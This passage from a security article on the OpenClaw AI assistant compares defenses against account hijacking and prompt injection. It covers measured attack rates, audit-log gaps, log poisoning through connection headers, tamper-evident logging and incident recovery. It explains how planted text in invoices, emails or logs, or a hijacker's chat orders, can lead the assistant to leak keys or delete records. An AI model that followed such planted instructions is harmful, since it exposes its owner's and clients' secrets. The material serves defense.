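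All these designs protect the owner's order from other text, so they assume that the order came from the owner. In a hijack, CaMeL would turn the thief's request into a plan, carry it out and prevent text in any invoice from interfering. The request's origin label would also be correct. Only the fixed policies, such as a rule that no plan may read the SSH key, could hinder the thief, and only if nobody can change them by chat.

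### What the tested defenses achieved

Researchers have tested several added defenses on OpenClaw. Most of them examine or block tool calls instead of reducing what the assistant can reach.

| Defense | Model | Successful attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter and rules for tool calls (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% → 0% | 9 of 899 ordinary tool calls blocked or sent for review |
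| Approval layer (Shan and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% → 8.5% | Effect on ordinary tasks not measured |
| The same approval layer (Shan and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% → 80.9% | Effect on ordinary tasks not measured |
| Policy checks and filtering of actions (Jamshidi and colleagues) | Three models | Down 10 percentage points | Usefulness score from 0.93 to 0.89; typical delay from 420 to 468 milliseconds |

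The drop to zero looks best but is the least likely to carry over to other attacks. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules for the resources their attacks targeted, such as the cryptocurrency wallet, and they say they are not claiming general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped when the program sent it to a person for review. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but if the account has been hijacked, the hijacker might be the one who answers the review request.

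Shan and colleagues' scenarios include many direct orders, which makes them more relevant to a hijack than most injection tests. Their defense layer looks for known patterns of dangerous behavior. It helped GPT-5.3-Codex most, blocking eight more of the 47 scenarios. It made almost no difference to the weakest models, which is disappointing because the layer is meant to make up for the model's weaknesses.

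In tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, the defenses reduced the measured risk by 0.15 when the attack tried to confuse the model about who was speaking. They left the risk from hidden instructions, which an attacker would put in an email or an invoice, about the same.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measure of how much a defense can interfere with legitimate work. With the model GLM-5, an add-on called Shield cut unsafe outcomes from 9.4% to 5.0%, but successful completion of legitimate work also fell, from 96.1% to 85.1%. If one task in a thousand contained an attack and Shield reduced completion of ordinary tasks as much as it did in the tests, then over 10,000 tasks it would prevent about 0.4 unsafe outcomes and cause about 1,100 more tasks to fail. The real loss may be smaller, since the study measured completion on tasks that also contained a risk,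 where a cautious defense is more likely to interfere.

Better defenses can reduce attacks with less loss of usefulness. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested protection against malicious skills on Claude Code, also with GLM-5. A rule-based filter called AgentSpec cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 29.4% but lowered the usefulness score from 0.829 to 0.581. The paper's own defense, SkillSonar, cut successful attacks to 10.4% and kept usefulness at 0.815. *ClawGuard* (2026) reports attack success rates below 15% in nearly all its tests of malicious skills and outside tools, where other defenses often left weaker models at around 30%. Both papers evaluate their own defenses, so independent tests might be less favorable.

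### The objection that a limited assistant is a useless one

Shan and colleagues explain the objection to limiting an assistant's access. An agent that installs software has to be able to download and run programs, and an agent that manages files has to be able to change them. An attacker can use each ability that makes the assistant valuable. People install OpenClaw because it can do things they didn't plan for, and an owner who had to predict every task in advance would have little reason to use it instead of a script.

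One reply is that no single task needs all of this access. Ines could have separate agents for email, bookkeeping and the website, and OpenClaw lets her give each its own tools and sandbox. This works well against injection, because an instruction in an email would reach an agent that can't access the website. It works less well against a hijack, because if all three agents take orders from her WhatsApp number, the hijacker can write to each of them. Separate agents help against a hijack only if she controls the most powerful one some other way, for instance from the computer it runs on.

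A credential broker avoids part of the tradeoff because the assistant can still do the work. Temporary access avoids another part. Ines could keep the assistant's permissions narrow and widen them at her computer for an unusual job, as long as nobody can widen them by chat. This would be inconvenient when she needs something unusual while away from her computer, but it would probably bother her less than a filter that interferes with ordinary tasks every day. However, the tests above measured filters, so they provide little evidence of how much narrower access would inconvenience a real owner.

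These replies don't fully answer the objection. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit its rule, such as background work that nobody wants to supervise. And an owner who wants to do anything by text message can't also prevent a hijacker from doing it. The choice is easier to make one ability at a time. For example, many people would like to retrieve an invoice while on a train, but few need to retrieve a private key that way.

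### The defenses compared

| Defense | Against a hijacker | Against an injector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender allowlist | None | Stops only direct messages from strangers | Doesn't apply to content |
| Separate computer or user account | Protects what the owner keeps elsewhere | Protects what the owner keeps elsewhere | The owner signs in to everything again |
| Sandbox | Keeps commands away from the host's files | Keeps commands away from the host's files | Elevated mode; flaws in the container |
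| Folder limit | Helps if there is no unrestricted shell | Helps if there is no unrestricted shell | The shell ignores it |
| Separate browser profile | Limits which websites the attacker can use | Limits which websites the attacker can use | Sync and saved passwords |
| Fewer tools | Strong | Strong | Lost abilities |
| Command allowlist | Limits commands, whoever orders them | Limits commands, whoever orders them | Text that the shell reads differently; powerful permitted programs |
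| Outbound network rules | Weak, because replies still reach the attacker | Good, if the list is tight | Trusted sites where an attacker can have an account |
| Credential broker | Prevents copying of the secret but not its use | Prevents copying of the secret but not its use | Requests that create or reveal other credentials |
| Rule of Two | Weak, unless the owner's chat counts as untrusted | Good | Many useful tasks need all three properties |
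| Separating plan from data, as in CaMeL | Only its fixed policies help | Strong | False values in the data; tasks that are hard to plan ahead |
| Out-of-band approval | Strong, if the owner reads the prompt | Good, if the owner reads the prompt | Habitual approval |

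## Action logs, detection and recovery

An action log can help an owner notice or reconstruct an attack that gets past these limits. It records the orders the assistant received, the tools it called, the approvals people gave and the results. It can also deter misuse, but mainly by people who expect the log to identify them. A colleague who writes to the assistant from his own number might hesitate to ask for Ines's tax records. The log does little to deter a thief who has taken over Ines's account, because the thief's orders appear under her number.

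None of this recovers a secret that the assistant has already sent. If the log shows which keys the attacker saw, Ines can replace them, but she can't replace the contents of her tax records.

### What a useful entry contains

The table lists what Ines would want to know about one step of the hijack described earlier. The last column shows how much of this is in OpenClaw's audit ledger. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the ledger records activity but not its content.

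| Field | Example from the hijack | In OpenClaw's audit ledger? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:05 | Yes |
| Channel | WhatsApp | Only if the owner turns on message records |
| Sender ID | Ines's number | Only as a code, and only if the owner turns this on |
| Order | "Show me the file with the service keys" | No |
| Content read | The key file | No |
| Tool call | The shell command that opened the file | The tool's name, but not the command |
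| Approval | None requested | A separate record keeps decisions, without the command |
| Result | Keys sent to Ines's chat | Only whether the tool succeeded |

The content the assistant read matters most after a prompt injection. Ines's own request to enter an invoice would be harmless, so to find the attacker's instruction, she would need to know which documents the assistant opened.

With the default settings, the ledger would show that the agent ran at 02:14 and used the shell successfully. If Ines had been asleep, she would know from this that something was wrong, but not which keys to replace. To find out, she would need the session transcript, which includes commands and their output.

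The ledger keeps entries for 30 days, up to a limit of 100,000. The gateway also writes ordinary log files about things such as connections and errors, but OpenClaw's *Logging* says the program deletes the dated files after 24 hours. An owner who checks them once a week will miss most of the week's entries. The ledger can also have gaps, and the documentation warns that "absence of a row proves nothing". OpenClaw writes to the ledger in the background and may lose entries in a crash.

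According to OpenClaw's *Audit records*, the program doesn't infer who someone is from a device ID, a display name or a shared credential. This rule is sensible because OpenClaw's sender checks often used to rely on names.

### Whether the gateway can tell which device sent an order

A log would be much more useful after a hijack if it recorded which device sent each order. This should be possible on WhatsApp, which sets up a separate encrypted session between each of the sender's devices and each of the recipient's (Meta, 2021). Be'ery (2024) points out in *WhatsApp with privacy?* that the recipient can therefore tell which device sent a message. He found that WhatsApp's web client stores a list that distinguishes a contact's main phone from their linked devices. Meta declined to treat this as a bug because the protocol works that way by design.

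Red Hot Cyber's *WhatsApp Device Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that WhatsApp has since made partial changes to stop attackers from identifying details such as a device's operating system. The encryption would presumably still have to distinguish between the devices.

As a linked device, OpenClaw should receive the same information, but its audit ledger has no documented field for the sending device. If the ledger recorded it, Ines could see that her orders came from her phone and the attacker's from a device that had appeared that evening. The gateway could also hold orders from any new device until she confirmed the device on the computer. That would have stopped the attacker who linked a browser through the fake voting page, but not a thief holding her phone.

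Telegram gives bots less information. Telegram Bot Api Client's *Message Struct Reference*, which documents an older third-party library, lists the sender's ID, name and language, the chat, the text and the date, but no device or session. An unexpected language might be a sign of a hijacked account, though an attacker could easily match the owner's language.

### Secrets in logs and transcripts

In May, OpenClaw masked secrets before writing logs and transcripts to disk. OpenClaw's *Gateway logging* says that log files now contain the original values, which the program masks only when someone views the log through OpenClaw or exports it. It doesn't mask secrets in transcripts or tool results. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* still said in September that masking was always on, so an owner who relies on that page may be too careless with the files.

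The change probably makes the assistant more reliable, since masking can damage ordinary source code that resembles a password. But it may also give a hijacker who asks for old transcripts every secret in them. Investigators rarely need the full secrets to reconstruct an attack. OpenClaw's masking keeps the first six and last four characters of a long secret, which is usually enough to identify which key leaked.

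The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that overly loose folder permissions also expose the files to other users of the computer. OpenClaw suggests deleting old transcripts that the owner doesn't need. This limits what a thief can find, but may also destroy evidence of an attack that nobody has noticed yet.

### Instructions hidden in logs

Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company found while setting up the program. The researchers had asked the assistant to fix some configuration problems, and it read the gateway's log to find the cause. The log contained thousands of warnings, some of which included text supplied by whoever had tried to connect. An outsider could put almost 14,800 characters into the log by opening a connection and closing it before logging in. The assistant would read that text the next time somebody asked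 it to investigate a problem.

In Eye Security's test, the assistant noticed the planted instructions and warned the user, and the researchers couldn't reliably get it to obey them. GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026, GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm) confirms the flaw in versions up to 2026.2.12 and rates it low severity. Version 2026.2.13 removes control characters from the text and limits its length.

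The low rating is fair, because the attacker has to reach the gateway and then wait for a model to read the log. Other records can also carry instructions. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes how output from background tasks could enter later prompts as trusted system events. Transcripts can contain whole emails and web pages, including any instructions an attacker put there.

This matters most after an attack, when an owner may well ask the assistant to look through its own records. The assistant would then read the attacker's text again with all its tools available. It is safer for owners to read the records themselves or give them to a model without tools.

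### Keeping a log the assistant can't change

By default, the assistant's shell commands run under the same user account as the gateway, so they can change or delete the gateway's logs. OpenClaw's developers trust anyone who can modify the gateway's files, so they would probably not consider this a vulnerability. After Ines's hijacker deleted the WhatsApp messages, the transcript on her computer still contained them, but the hijacker could have told the assistant to delete the transcript too. Running the assistant's commands in a sandbox would prevent this.

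Another solution is to send a copy of each log entry to a different computer. OpenClaw can export its logs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. The receiving computer should keep them in append-only storage, where the gateway can add entries but can't change or delete them. A hijacker could still stop new entries or send false ones, but couldn't erase those that had already arrived. If the gateway normally sends something every few minutes, a long gap is also a warning sign.

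Hash chaining makes changes to a log detectable. A hash function, written H below, turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The code for each entry also depends on the code before it. Here is a chain of two entries, with invented codes that are much shorter than real ones:

- Entry 1 is "02:14, shell opened the key file". Its code is H(entry 1) = 7c1e.
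- Entry 2 is "02:15, reply sent to Ines's chat". Its code is H(7c1e + entry 2) = b802.

If the attacker changes entry 1 to say that the shell opened a weather report, its code becomes 41d9, and H(41d9 + entry 2) no longer equals b802. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can calculate new codes for both entries, so Ines also has to keep the latest code, b802, somewhere the assistant can't reach, such as another computer. She can then detect the change. She can also tell if someone deletes entry 2, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of one entry. The chain can't restore what the attacker removed, and it doesn't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it.

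Logs on the assistant's computer won't show what an attacker does with a stolen key on another computer. The service that accepts the key may record this, but the record is hard to interpret if Ines and the assistant use the same account. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* describes a workplace assistant with its own accounts, so its actions appear separately in each connected tool's log. Ines could likewise give her assistant its own login on her client's server. She could then see every use of that login, including any from a computer she didn't recognize.

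### How much time an alert saves

Like the warning before a delayed action, an alert has to reach the owner out-of-band. In a hypothetical case, a program on another computer monitors the log and alerts Ines through a different app when the assistant opens a key file. The attacker asks for the keys at 02:14 and receives them 20 seconds later. Once Ines sees the alert, she needs ten minutes to revoke them.

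| What happens | Ines finds out after | The stolen keys work for about |
|---|---|---|
| She is awake when the alert arrives | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| She sees the alert when she wakes at 07:00 | 4 hours 46 minutes | 5 hours |
| There is no alert, and she checks the log at 18:00 | 15 hours 46 minutes | 16 hours |

In every case the attacker has the keys in 20 seconds and could log in to the client's server before the alert arrives. The alert only reduces how long the keys remain useful. Preventing the theft requires a check before the assistant opens the file, such as an approval or an access limit. The monitoring program could stop the gateway automatically, which would help against an attacker who needs several messages to find what they want, but every false alarm would then leave Ines without her assistant.

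### Detecting unusual actions

*Your Agent Ran All Night. Do You Know What It Did?*, a blog post by the vendor Constellation Network, describes typical detection rules for OpenClaw. These rules flag a message sent twice to the same person, the first use of a tool, a sudden rise in blocked actions, or a new installation. The software can also watch the agent's instruction and settings files and send a warning through Slack or Discord.

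Most of these rules would miss the theft of Ines's keys, because her assistant uses the shell every day, it replied in her usual chat, and no policy blocked anything. Watching the settings would work better against an attacker who tries to keep access, for example by adding another number to the sender allowlist.

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, about 1% of ordinary tool calls set off the defense, which gives a rough idea of how often such rules raise false alarms. If Ines's assistant makes 200 tool calls a day, that rate would produce

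200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day,

or 730 a year. With the invented 1% yearly chance of an account takeover used earlier, she would get about 73,000 false alarms for every real takeover. She would stop reading them long before then. The actual rate could be higher or lower, since those rules covered only a few kinds of attack.

Like confirmation prompts, alerts would be better reserved for rare and serious actions, such as opening a key file or changing the sender allowlist. If Ines's own orders trigger two alerts a month, she can usually recognize each one because she has just given the order. However, she won't be alerted to an attacker who only reads her email, because her assistant does that too often for it to trigger an alert.

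### What to do after a suspected hijack

Solomon Neas' *Agent Incident Runbook* observes that people often take the right steps in the wrong order, such as reading logs while the automation is still running. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* advises owners to contain the problem, replace credentials, check for changes and then collect evidence. For a hijacked messaging account, a reasonable order is:

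1. **Stop the gateway.** This stops the assistant from taking orders and starting scheduled jobs, whoever set them up. Ines should do it at the computer, and also quit the Mac app if it manages the gateway. If the assistant had an unrestricted shell, she should disconnect the computer from the network too, because programs the attacker started may still be running. If she is away from home, she should begin with the next step, which she can do on her phone.

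2. **Remove unknown linked devices.** Until she does, the attacker can read her messages, including any about the recovery. Meta says WhatsApp shows when each device was last used, so she should take a screenshot before removing anything. She should check the assistant's account as well, since the attacker may have linked a device there.

3. **Secure the account.** Otherwise the attacker may simply come back. Ines should set an account PIN and turn on fingerprint or face recognition, which WhatsApp then requires before it links another device. If the attacker has moved the account to another phone, she has to recover it first.

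4. **Revoke exposed credentials.** She should do this from a different computer, starting with keys that open other people's systems. Deleting a key from her own disk doesn't affect the attacker's copy, so she has to cancel it at the service that accepts it. Unless she has a log the attacker couldn't change, she should assume that every secret within the assistant's reach leaked. She shouldn't put the new keys on the assistant's computer yet, because something the attacker left there could steal them too.

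5. **Look for scheduled jobs and changed settings.** These can let the attacker back in after the account is secure. She should check the sender allowlist, permanent command approvals, memory files and plugins. After an attack through an unrestricted shell, she also needs to check the operating system's own scheduled tasks and the SSH keys that can log in to the computer. At this stage she should only make notes, since deleting a suspicious job also deletes evidence.

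6. **Preserve evidence.** Ines should copy the whole OpenClaw folder to an encrypted disk before she removes anything or restarts the gateway, which deletes expired ledger entries when it starts. Older versions keep their log files in the system's temporary folder, which some computers empty when they restart, so she should copy those too. Neas recommends preserving evidence immediately after stopping the assistant. That is better if someone can copy the files while Ines revokes the keys, but she shouldn't leave the keys working just to make a copy.

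7. **Clean up and restart.** Ines can now remove the attacker's changes, install the new credentials and start the gateway with direct messages turned off. On Telegram, this precaution matters because Telegram holds undelivered messages for up to 24 hours, and the attacker's last orders may be among them. She should run OpenClaw's security audit before she turns messages back on.

If the attacker had an unrestricted shell, even a careful search may miss something, so reinstalling the operating system is safer than cleaning it up. Ines should restore only files she has checked, because a full backup could bring back the attacker's jobs and false memories.
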